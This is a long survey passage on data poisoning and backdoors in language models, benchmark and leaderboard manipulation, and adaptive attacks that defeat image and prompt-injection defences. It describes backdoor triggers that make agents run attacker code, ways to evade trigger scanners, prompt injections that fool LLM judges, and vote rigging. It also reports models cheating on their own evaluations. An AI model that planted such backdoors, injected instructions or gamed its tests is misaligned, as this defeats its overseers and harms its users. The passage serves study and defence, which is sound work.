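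In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed at random into the training data. The researchers came from the AI developer Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Their models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They trained each combination of model size, data amount and number of poisoned documents three times.

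The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The team measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. A hundred documents were not enough, but with 250 the attack succeeded at every model size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest.

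The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage of the training data in the team's smaller experiments. In one, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the team fine-tuned an existing chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (trained it further on a smaller set of examples), to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack, probably because clean examples don't contain the trigger and so do little to contradict what the model has learned about it.

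Gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour needs more poison. Their largest model was small by commercial standards. They also did not test whether backdoors from initial training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant.

### Extensions in 2026

Later experiments suggest that the number of poisoned documents needed depends on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to make a 4-billion-parameter model use a software tool secretly. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when those examples made up almost half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their percentage of the data. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model also misbehaved without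 the trigger, which made it easy to catch.

The number of poisoned examples does not provide a safe threshold either, because some work much better than others. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), attack success rates ranged from 3 to 80 percent across different selections of the same number of examples from the same pool.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied both questions that the 2025 experiment left open. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string that the attacker must put where the agent will read it. The other was ordinary text that already appears on the target's machines, such as a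 company's name in a file path.

With 0.1 percent of the data poisoned, the ordinary trigger worked on 92.7 percent of prompts in the largest finished model, 51.9 percent in the middle one and 13.1 percent in the smallest. The team counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the harmful command. A score of 92.7 percent could therefore mean that only about 8 percent of attempts succeeded on average, though that might be enough for an attacker with many targets.

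The rare string worked on 10.5 percent of prompts in the largest model. When the team reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005 percent of the data, the string worked on 1.4 percent of prompts in a single run, whereas 250 documents had a reliable effect in the gibberish experiment. Hu's team did not vary the amount of training data, so their results don't show whether the number of documents needed for this behaviour stays constant as the data grow.

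Ordinary tests would have missed the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks after their initial training, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean model. On a standard set of command-line tasks, the poisoned agents never produced the harmful command.

### Where the data came from

One reply is to rely on provenance, a record of where each training example came from and who could have changed it. Durán already counts how developers collect and curate data as a reliability indicator. Good provenance narrows down who could have poisoned the data. If a hospital trains a model on its own scans and logs every change, far fewer people could have tampered with the data than if a company trains on the public web.

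A respected source's name is weak evidence that web text is free of poison. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's tokens, enough to poison about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a public training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studied public discussion pages and found that attackers can also add text to other people's sites. Since a training set might leave such text out, the paper also presents a method for estimating how much of it survives web crawling and filtering.

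Filters help only if they miss very little. If 250 poisoned documents are enough, an attacker who plants 2,500 can still succeed after a filter removes nine out of ten. Detection rates also vary widely between attacks. *RPP* (2026) compares detection methods, including spectral signatures, which looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's internal responses to its training examples. This method caught 93.1 percent of the poisoned examples from BadNets, an early attack, but only 12.1 percent of those from Narcissus, a later one whose poisoned images keep their correct labels. Another method, ASSET, caught 92.1 percent of the Narcissus examples but 52.9 percent of those from a third attack. A developer who doesn't know which attack to expect can't be sure of choosing the right filter. Filters for documents that a model looks up while answering have the same problem. In *TriShieldRAG*,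 Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) cut the success rate of a fixed attack from 79 to 1 percent, but an attack adapted to their filter still succeeded 62 percent of the time.

Inspecting examples one at a time can also miss poison that works only in combination with clean data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found poisoned examples that installed no backdoor when a model trained on them alone but did so reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task. Their explanation is that a model trained only on poisoned examples can't tell which of their shared features matters. The clean examples share all of those features except the trigger, so adding them lets the model identify it.

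A client who hires an outside firm to train a model could demand a mathematical proof that the firm ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Goldwasser's team warn that the client must also supply or verify the random numbers used in training, because their attack changes only those numbers. Such proofs require far more computation than the training itself. They are also less useful when the client is paying for the firm's expertise, because there is then no agreed algorithm to check.

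### Searching for the trigger

Defenders can also examine the finished model for a trigger. One scanner has a language model generate text freely to see whether it repeats any poisoned training data it memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of this idea on a model whose trigger was an obsessively enthusiastic way of writing about Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor.

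Triggers that combine several strings are also harder to find. Kaneko tested a backdoor that activates only when the input contains every string in a set, and used an existing search method to get examples from the attacked model. These examples were enough to reconstruct the rule for up to eight strings, but most attempts failed with ten.

A search that works on known backdoors can fail completely once the attacker knows how it works, so a clean scan is evidence only against attackers who did not prepare for that scan. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) found part of the trigger phrase by analysing the weights, without running the model. The method succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. When the attacker changed the fine-tuning to avoid the parts of the model that the method examines, the method succeeded on none of 16, and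 the attack still worked every time in the models where Khilar measured this. Traces of the trigger remained in the weights, so a better search might find them.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If detection can fail, a defender may treat every model as suspect and try to remove any backdoor it might contain. The simplest way is to keep training the model on clean data. In the language-switching experiment, this slowly weakened the backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. It had little effect on Hu's agents, where the ordinary trigger worked on 92.0 percent of prompts after the first stage of clean training and on 92.7 percent at the end. Goldwasser and her co-authors prove that an attacker can rebuild any network, at a similar size and with one extra layer, so that further training by gradient descent, the usual method, does not change it. But a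 client who noticed that training had no effect would have good reason to be suspicious.

In randomised smoothing, the user runs the model on many copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers, so a small change to the input can't alter the result much. This stops a backdoor that depends on changes much smaller than the noise. But an attacker who knows the noise level can build a backdoor that uses larger changes, and raising the noise to block these makes the model less accurate.

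*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) proves that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it or seeing the weights. The methods draw on random self-reducibility. Suppose, for example, that the correct answers follow a function with $f(x+r)=f(x)+f(r)$, where the inputs are whole numbers that wrap around at some limit, like hours on a clock. To find $f(x)$, the user picks a random $r$, asks the model for $f(x+r)$ and $f(r)$, and subtracts. Each of these inputs is random whatever $x$ is, so a trigger in $x$ has no effect. If the model is wrong on 1 percent of random inputs, the subtraction is right at least 98 percent of the time, and the user can repeat it with new values of $r$ and take the most common answer.

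This works only if the true answers follow a rule that connects each input to random ones. Nobody knows of such a rule for road signs, where adding a random picture to a photograph of a stop sign produces a meaningless image.

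## How benchmark scores and leaderboards are manipulated

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a leaderboard ranks models by their scores. Developers use high scores to advertise new models and buyers use them to choose between products, so a few points can be worth a lot of money. Unlike poisoned training data, which changes a model's behaviour without changing its score, manipulating a benchmark can raise the score without changing how good the model is.

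### Test questions in the training data

The most direct way to inflate a score is to train the model on the test. Let $a$ be the share of unseen questions the model gets right, and $c$ the share of test questions whose answers it has memorised. If the memorised questions are otherwise like the rest, its expected score is

$$a+c(1-a).$$

A model that can answer 60 percent of new questions and has memorised a quarter of the test will score 70 percent.

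Anyone can deliberately train a model on a benchmark's test set when the questions and answers are public. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) says that publishing some test data helps developers see what a benchmark expects, but that publishing all of it invites manipulation. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) cites a demonstration by Suri and colleagues that models trained directly on test sets can subvert leaderboards that use public test data.

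Contamination also happens by accident, because developers collect text in bulk from the web, where popular benchmarks are available. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, calls this the most visible case of a wider problem, in which leaked questions and wrong reference answers produce scores that reflect pattern matching more than ability.

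### Publishing the best of many tries

Even when every score is genuine, a developer can get a misleading result from a sound benchmark by testing several variants of a model and publishing only the highest score. For example, a developer might test ten equally good variants, each with a score whose standard error is 1 point, so luck typically moves it by about a point in either direction. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance that all ten are below $m$ points is $\Phi(m)^{10}$, where $\Phi(m)$ is the chance that a single error is below $m$. This chance reaches one half at $m=1.5$, and the largest error averages 1.54 points. The published score is therefore expected to be about 1.5 points too high. The expected excess is 0.56 points with two variants and about 2.0 with 27.

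Variants of one model tend to be lucky on the same questions, which reduces the gain from picking the one with the best score. If the errors of any two variants have correlation $\rho$, the expected gain from picking the best of ten is $1.54\sqrt{1-\rho}$ points, or 1.1 points when $\rho=0.5$. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate that 27 related variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. Outsiders usually know neither the number of variants nor their similarity, so Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden tries there could have been without invalidating a published lead.

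They compared 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of openly available models, to test whether the higher-ranked model had really beaten the lower. In 391 pairs, the lead was too small to support that claim, even before allowing for selection among hidden tries.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now simply Arena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The operators turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a model with rating $r_i$ beats one with rating $r_j$ with probability

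$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}.$$

A lead of 100 points means winning 64 percent of the time, and a lead of 10 points means winning 51.4 percent.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that a few companies had tested many variants privately and could publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Private testing also gave companies more of the visitors' prompts, which they could use for training. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) together received less than a third.

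To see how much repeated submissions could raise a score, the team submitted one model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The team's simulations are harder to use because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

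Arena replied that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, under a policy that had been public since March 2024. It objected that the 100-point gain came from a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, fading to zero as new votes come in. It also pointed out that the error margins of the two identical copies overlapped.

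The objection to the simulation is fair, but the main complaint holds despite the overlapping margins. The copies were identical, so they differed only by luck, which a developer exploits by publishing the best of several scores. Where four rivals fall within a 17-point gap, even 11 points could move a model past some of them. The bias also fades only as new votes outnumber the old ones. If a rating combines 3,000 votes from the selection stage with 3,000 later ones, roughly half of the bias remains.

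The two sides also disagreed about training on Arena data. When Singh's team raised the share of this data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. The operators replied that this doesn't establish a gain on Arena itself, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. The result does suggest that training on similar questions can raise a score far more than general ability.

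A model that does well on a leaderboard may also differ from the one released to the public. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena's leaderboard that was customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Arena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and they added the publicly released version to the leaderboard.

Arena has since fixed some of these faults. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* introduced a public list of retired models in June 2025, after Singh's team found that 205 models had disappeared from the voting without notice. Arena's note on ranking explains that the leaderboard now shows the range of ranks that each model's error margin allows. Under the April 2026 policy, Arena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after its release. A developer who offers a model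 on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the Arena version and the released version are identical.

Developers may still test many variants, see the results privately and withdraw the variants they don't like. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be published and for a limit on the number of variants tested at a time, for example three, but the 2026 policy includes neither. Pre-release testing is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests, alongside about 400 public models.

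### Rigged votes

Outsiders can also manipulate a leaderboard based on public votes if they can tell which model they are voting for. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, trained simple classifiers on the words in models' replies. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers recognised most of the 22 models tested with more than 95 percent accuracy. An attacker can then keep sending prompts and vote for the target model whenever it appears.

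The team simulated this attack on past voting data. Moving the second-placed model to first took 696 votes, and moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. The lowest-ranked model they considered needed only 381 votes to rise four places, because it had fewer genuine votes to outweigh. Most contests don't include the target model, so the 3,127 votes required about 206,000 prompts. If the leaderboard had no defences, the main expense would have been about $440 to build the classifier.

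Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker can also raise a target model's ranking by rigging votes in contests between other models. This works because Bradley–Terry ratings depend on one another. If the target has often beaten another model, a vote that raises that model's rating also makes the target's past wins count for more. In a simulation built on 1.7 million past votes, 20,000 rigged votes raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only in the target's own contests. This assumed that the attacker always knew which models were competing. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, two versions of the method raised the target by averages of five and three places.

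Huang's team told the operators about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with them on defences. The operators knew of no real attempt to rig the ranking at that point. Arena already had bot detection and vote limits, and was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. Such measures make an attack more expensive but not impossible. Huang and colleagues estimate that rejecting repeated prompts would cost an attacker about $2.20 per prompt, or about $450,000 for 206,000 prompts.

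Detecting suspicious votes works less well. Min's team found that an attacker who cast about a fifth of their votes normally cut the detection rate to 20 percent and lost less than 15 percent of the gain in rank. When the defenders discarded votes that contradicted past results, the attack still raised the model's rank by six or seven places.

### Answers written for an automated judge

Human votes take weeks to collect, so many benchmarks use a language model as the judge. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested three of these with a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the question. The text answered nothing, yet a GPT-4 judge gave it these results:

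| Benchmark | Questions | Null model | Best verified model, to October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, corrected for length) | 805 | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 500 | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 80 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The judge receives its instructions, the question and the answers as one stretch of text. The null model's answer imitates the layout of that text, so the judge mistakes part of the answer for the material it is supposed to compare. This is a prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material that a language model reads divert it from the user's task. The team improved the answer's text by random search on public questions from other sources, so keeping the test questions secret would not have stopped the attack.

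Answers that only praised themselves won less than 1 percent of the time on AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval's length correction, meant to stop long-winded answers from winning, raised the null model's win rate because its text was short. Without the correction, the rate was 76.9 percent. A person who read a few of the answers would have noticed the cheating immediately. Zheng and colleagues think an attacker could produce a subtler attack, but they did not build one.

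### Models that game their own tests

The adversary can also be the model under test, even if nobody at the developer intends to cheat. In June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited faults in the test environment or used methods the task prohibited. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup.

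METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The test suite provides little evidence about such long tasks because, as The Decoder reports, only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating also removed all the data for several of the informative long tasks.

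Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model succeeds within the rules, but may understate what it could do if it had to work honestly. If cheating counts as success, the model gets credit for an ability it has not demonstrated. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but advises against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

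Models cheat at such different rates that a single benchmark can favour one over another for this reason alone. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok on CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety. These rates also depend on what counts as cheating. The researchers planted files containing the answers and did not expressly forbid the models to use them, according to 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use, so they may behave differently in real use.

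### Manipulation and honest error

Benchmark scores can be wrong without anyone manipulating them. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 studies and finds many faults that don't involve cheating, such as biased data, poor documentation and failure to separate real differences from noise. Honest errors can raise or lower a score. For example, a programming test that checks for a requirement missing from the task description will fail correct programs. Manipulators deliberately push the score in the direction they want. Adding more questions or votes reduces random error, but it doesn't fix leaked answers or a judge that an attacker has learned to fool.

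Intent to manipulate a score can be hard to establish. Reiter (2025) describes how Alejandro Cuadron tested OpenAI's o1 model on SWE-bench Verified and got much lower scores than OpenAI had reported. OpenAI had adjusted the benchmark, which Reiter thinks could perhaps be justified, though he still calls it gaming. A buyer doesn't need to know the motive, because scores from different setups are not comparable either way.

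### Private questions and independent re-runs

Keeping test questions private stops developers from downloading them, but it also stops outsiders from finding errors in them. The questions may not stay private, because the evaluator has to send them to the model, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers can record them.

TecnoAndroid's *MiniMax M3.1 Flash sotto accusa* reports a suspicion that the Chinese company MiniMax captured benchmark questions sent to its servers. The benchmark, AA-Omniscience, has about 6,000 questions, of which only 600 are public. An earlier MiniMax model was tested through the company's servers more than a week before it could be downloaded. When its successor scored unexpectedly well, an online commentator altered a question so that the right answer changed. The new model reportedly still gave the old answer, while the other models he tried did not.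 Because he used a public question, his experiment suggests memorisation but doesn't show that MiniMax captured the private questions. Evaluators could avoid this risk by running models on their own machines, but only if the developers release the weights, and often only after a delay.

Independent re-runs can expose unusual settings like those in the o1 case. They help less against selective reporting if the evaluator uses the same questions, because a variant that happened to suit those questions will benefit from them again. Fresh questions or votes remove that advantage, but halving the standard error takes four times as many. Evaluators also need access to the model, which can come with conditions such as OpenAI's right to review METR's post.

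Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard should have an audit trail. Its operators would publish audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked questions, and a second score on any cleaner subset. A large gap between the two scores would suggest memorisation, provided the subsets were equally difficult. Publishing the full trail for a private benchmark could reveal its questions, so an outside auditor would have to inspect them in confidence.

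## Why defences pass fixed robustness tests and fail adaptive attacks

A robustness test measures how often a system still behaves correctly under attack. The result depends on which attacks the testers chose, so it can mislead people even if nobody leaks the test's questions or rigs its scores. A static evaluation uses inputs or attacks fixed in advance, often ones that worked on earlier systems. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted against the particular defence under test. Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly used adaptive attacks to defeat defences that scored well in their designers' tests.

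### A test reports the strongest attack tried

Suppose testers have a set $T$ of attacks, and attack $a$ turns input $x$ into $a(x)$. If they count an input as safe only when the model withstands every attack, the accuracy they measure is

$$\Pr[f(a(x))=y \text{ for every } a\in T].$$

Adding an attack to $T$ can lower accuracy under attack but never raise it, so the measured accuracy is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. The test doesn't show how far below that bound the true value lies. A score of 80 percent may mean that 80 percent of inputs have no damaging version, or that many of those inputs do have one and the testers' method failed to find it.

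Measured accuracy also depends on how testers combine attacks. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 40 of 100 images. Reporting either attack alone gives an accuracy of 60 percent. But if they fool the model on different images, an attacker who tries both succeeds on 80, and accuracy is 20 percent. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend counting an image as a failure if any of the attacks succeeds on it. They also point out that a defender has the harder task of showing that no attack works, since an attacker needs only one.

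### Blocking the search without removing the weakness

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which describes how a small change to each pixel alters the loss. A defence that leaves attackers without useful gradients is said to cause gradient masking. The images that fool the classifier may all still exist, but an attack that relies on gradients can no longer find them.

The linear classifier from the section on held-out tests gave one image a score of 3, and an attacker could lower that to −2 by changing each of 10,000 pixels by 0.05. Suppose the program now rounds the score to two decimal places. A very small change to one pixel then usually leaves the rounded score the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The fast gradient sign method moves each pixel according to the sign of its gradient, so when the gradient is zero it doesn't change the image. The classifier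 would appear perfectly robust in a test that used only this attack, even though the original change to the pixels still lowers the score from 3 to −2.

An attacker can find that change in at least two ways. Someone who can inspect the program can ignore the rounding when computing the gradient. Someone who sees only the rounded scores can make larger random changes to the image, which typically move the score by about 0.05, enough to show after rounding. By combining the results of many such changes, the attacker can work out whether to raise or lower each pixel's value.

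Athalye and colleagues found three ways in which the design of a defence can hide gradients, each with its own remedy:

- The defence includes a step that has no usable gradient, such as rounding. The attacker runs the real defence on the image but substitutes a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient.
- The defence alters the image or the network at random on each run, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. The attacker averages the gradients from many runs.
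- The defence passes the image through such a long chain of computation that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. The attacker describes the image with different variables, chosen so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the chain.

Athalye's team also listed five warning signs of masking: a single-step attack does better than a many-step one; an attack that doesn't use the model's internals does better than one that does; the attack fails on some images even when it can change them without limit; random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack misses; and allowing larger changes doesn't increase the attack's success.

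The team warned that these signs might not cover every case, but other researchers started to treat them as a sufficient test. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that add random noise inside the network and concluded that a defence may show none of the five signs and still owe its score to masking. The checklist has the same limitation as other fixed tests.

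### The image defences of 2018 and 2020

Athalye's team examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as able to withstand an attacker with full access to the network, but none came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The team's attacks defeated six of these seven completely and the other partly, while staying within the original papers' limits on image changes.

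One of the seven, called thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, with more ones for brighter pixels. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack with full access to the network. Images made to fool a different network cut accuracy further, to 67 percent, which was a warning sign because an attack with full access should do more damage. When Athalye's team attacked the defence using a smooth approximation of the encoding, accuracy fell to 30 percent, compared with about 50 percent for adversarial training without the encoding. The designers had trained their network against a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

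Another defence randomly resized each image and padded its edges. Its designers said an attack that covered many of the random choices was "computationally impossible". Athalye's team carried one out by averaging gradients and reduced accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero.

The two defences that did not hide gradients kept the robustness their designers had claimed. One was the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues, whose accuracy under attack Athalye's team could not push below 47 percent. Its accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard is only slightly lower. So strong adaptive attacks don't defeat every defence, and a robustness claim that holds up under several of them deserves more confidence than one tested only by the defence's designers.

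Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team attacked 13 recent defences that had passed peer review at leading conferences and defeated all of them, at least in part. The designers of all but one agreed that the attacks worked. The necessary techniques already existed, but designers had often tested their defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without changing it to fit the new defence.

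The k-Winners-Take-All defence masks gradients on purpose. In each layer of the network, it keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which values survive, so the gradient at one point gives almost no information about nearby points. The designers reported 50.0 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined the defence with adversarial training. They also tested it on images made to fool a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest attack possible without access to the gradients. Tramèr and colleagues object that such attacks typically succeed less than half the time. They averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of each image to recover its general direction, and accuracy fell to 0.16 percent. The masking had therefore removed nearly all the protection that adversarial training normally gives.

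Some defences failed for reasons other than hidden gradients. One tried to detect altered images by adding noise and checking whether the network's scores shifted by an unusual amount. It reportedly caught 71.4 percent of attacks, but the altered images in that test were unusual in ways it could detect. The network was abnormally confident about some of them, and others were so close to the boundary between two classes that a little noise changed the answer. Tramèr's team instead made altered images whose scores resembled those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector caught none of them, though it did flag some ordinary images by mistake.

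Another defence relied so heavily on random numbers that it misclassified an unaltered image 5 to 10 percent of the time. An attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the defence failed.

Tramèr and colleagues accept that some versions of the underlying techniques might add robustness, but they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single attack would have defeated all 13 defences. If they are right, a leaderboard that runs the same attacks on every model can rank models by their resistance to those attacks, but someone still has to study each new defence and look for its particular weakness.

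### Twelve language-model defences

When researchers began building defences for language models, they returned for a while to fixed tests. These defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, or prompt injections, in which the hostile text comes from someone other than the user. Researchers often tested the defences on published lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs given little computing power.

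*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of these defences against adaptive attacks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Three defences add instructions to the model's prompt, for example by marking which text is trustworthy or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Three train the model on examples of attacks. Four are filters, separate programs that flag suspicious text. The last two use a secret, such as a hidden key that the model must repeat to show that the text it read did not divert it from its task.

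All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores how close each comes to the goal, and uses the most promising to produce the next batch. The four families differ mainly in who or what proposes the inputs. One uses gradients, which work less well on text than on images because words cannot change by tiny amounts. Another trains a language model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for inputs that score well. A third has a language model repeatedly rewrite the best earlier attempts. For the fourth, the team ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants wrote hostile text, watched how the AI agent reacted, and tried again.

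Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, failed on every test case. MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions, was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and travel tasks for AI agents. Attackers succeeded 2 percent of the time in its original paper and 96 percent of the time with adaptive attacks. Nasr's team checked all the attacks by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to exploit the scoring program instead of the defence. In one case, the attacker raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed nothing about the defence.

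This table compares fixed and adaptive prompt injection attacks on AgentDojo. The attack success rate is the share of tasks on which the attacker reached the goal. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with the benchmark. The adaptive attack is the rewriting method, which could make up to 800 attempts per task.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
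|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks text by trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (secret second run) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. Anyone who relied on that test would have concluded that the undefended model was safe and that every defence was equally good. The adaptive attack succeeded on three-quarters of the tasks against the undefended model, and only some defences helped against it. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard and MELON both had perfect scores in the fixed test, but PIGuard stopped only 29 percent of the adaptive attacks and MELON only 11 percent.

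Nasr's team left out systems in which an agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because injected text then cannot change the plan and the attack would have failed in most of the chosen tasks. The 12 failures are therefore not evidence against this design. Such systems can handle only some kinds of work, though, because an agent that has to decide what to do after reading an email cannot plan everything beforehand.

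### Measurements from 2026

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on two small models with several of the same defences. For each defence, they used the most successful attack of each kind. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate rose 20.1 percentage points, from 21.7 percent with fixed attacks to 41.8 percent with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose 11.5 points.

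These averages don't isolate the effect of adaptation. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive ones, which take more resources to run, ran on only 40. Because He and colleagues picked those 40 from cases in which the undefended model had already failed, the adaptive attackers started with easier targets. With 40 cases, one extra success adds 2.5 percentage points to the success rate, and taking the highest of several such noisy rates tends to push the result up.

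Another comparison from the same experiments avoids part of this problem. Averaged over all attacks of each type, the attack success rate against the undefended Qwen model was about the same in both tests, at 33.3 percent with fixed attacks and 32.1 percent with adaptive ones. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching showed no gap either. The gap was largest for defences that had looked excellent in the fixed test. The rate rose from 3.3 to 33.8 percent for PIGuard and from 3.9 to 20.8 percent for MELON. Since the undefended model's rate hardly changed, easier cases alone probably don't explain PIGuard's tenfold rise.

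He et al. think defences pass fixed tests and fail adaptive attacks because most defences check whether text resembles a known attack. An attacker can reword the text until it no longer resembles one, while keeping the same goal. Training on more attacks may not help if the attacks are too similar. In a pilot experiment, the team trained a model on examples from an automated attacker that had converged on a couple of successful patterns. The success rate of one unfamiliar family of attacks then rose from 25.7 to 30.7 percent.

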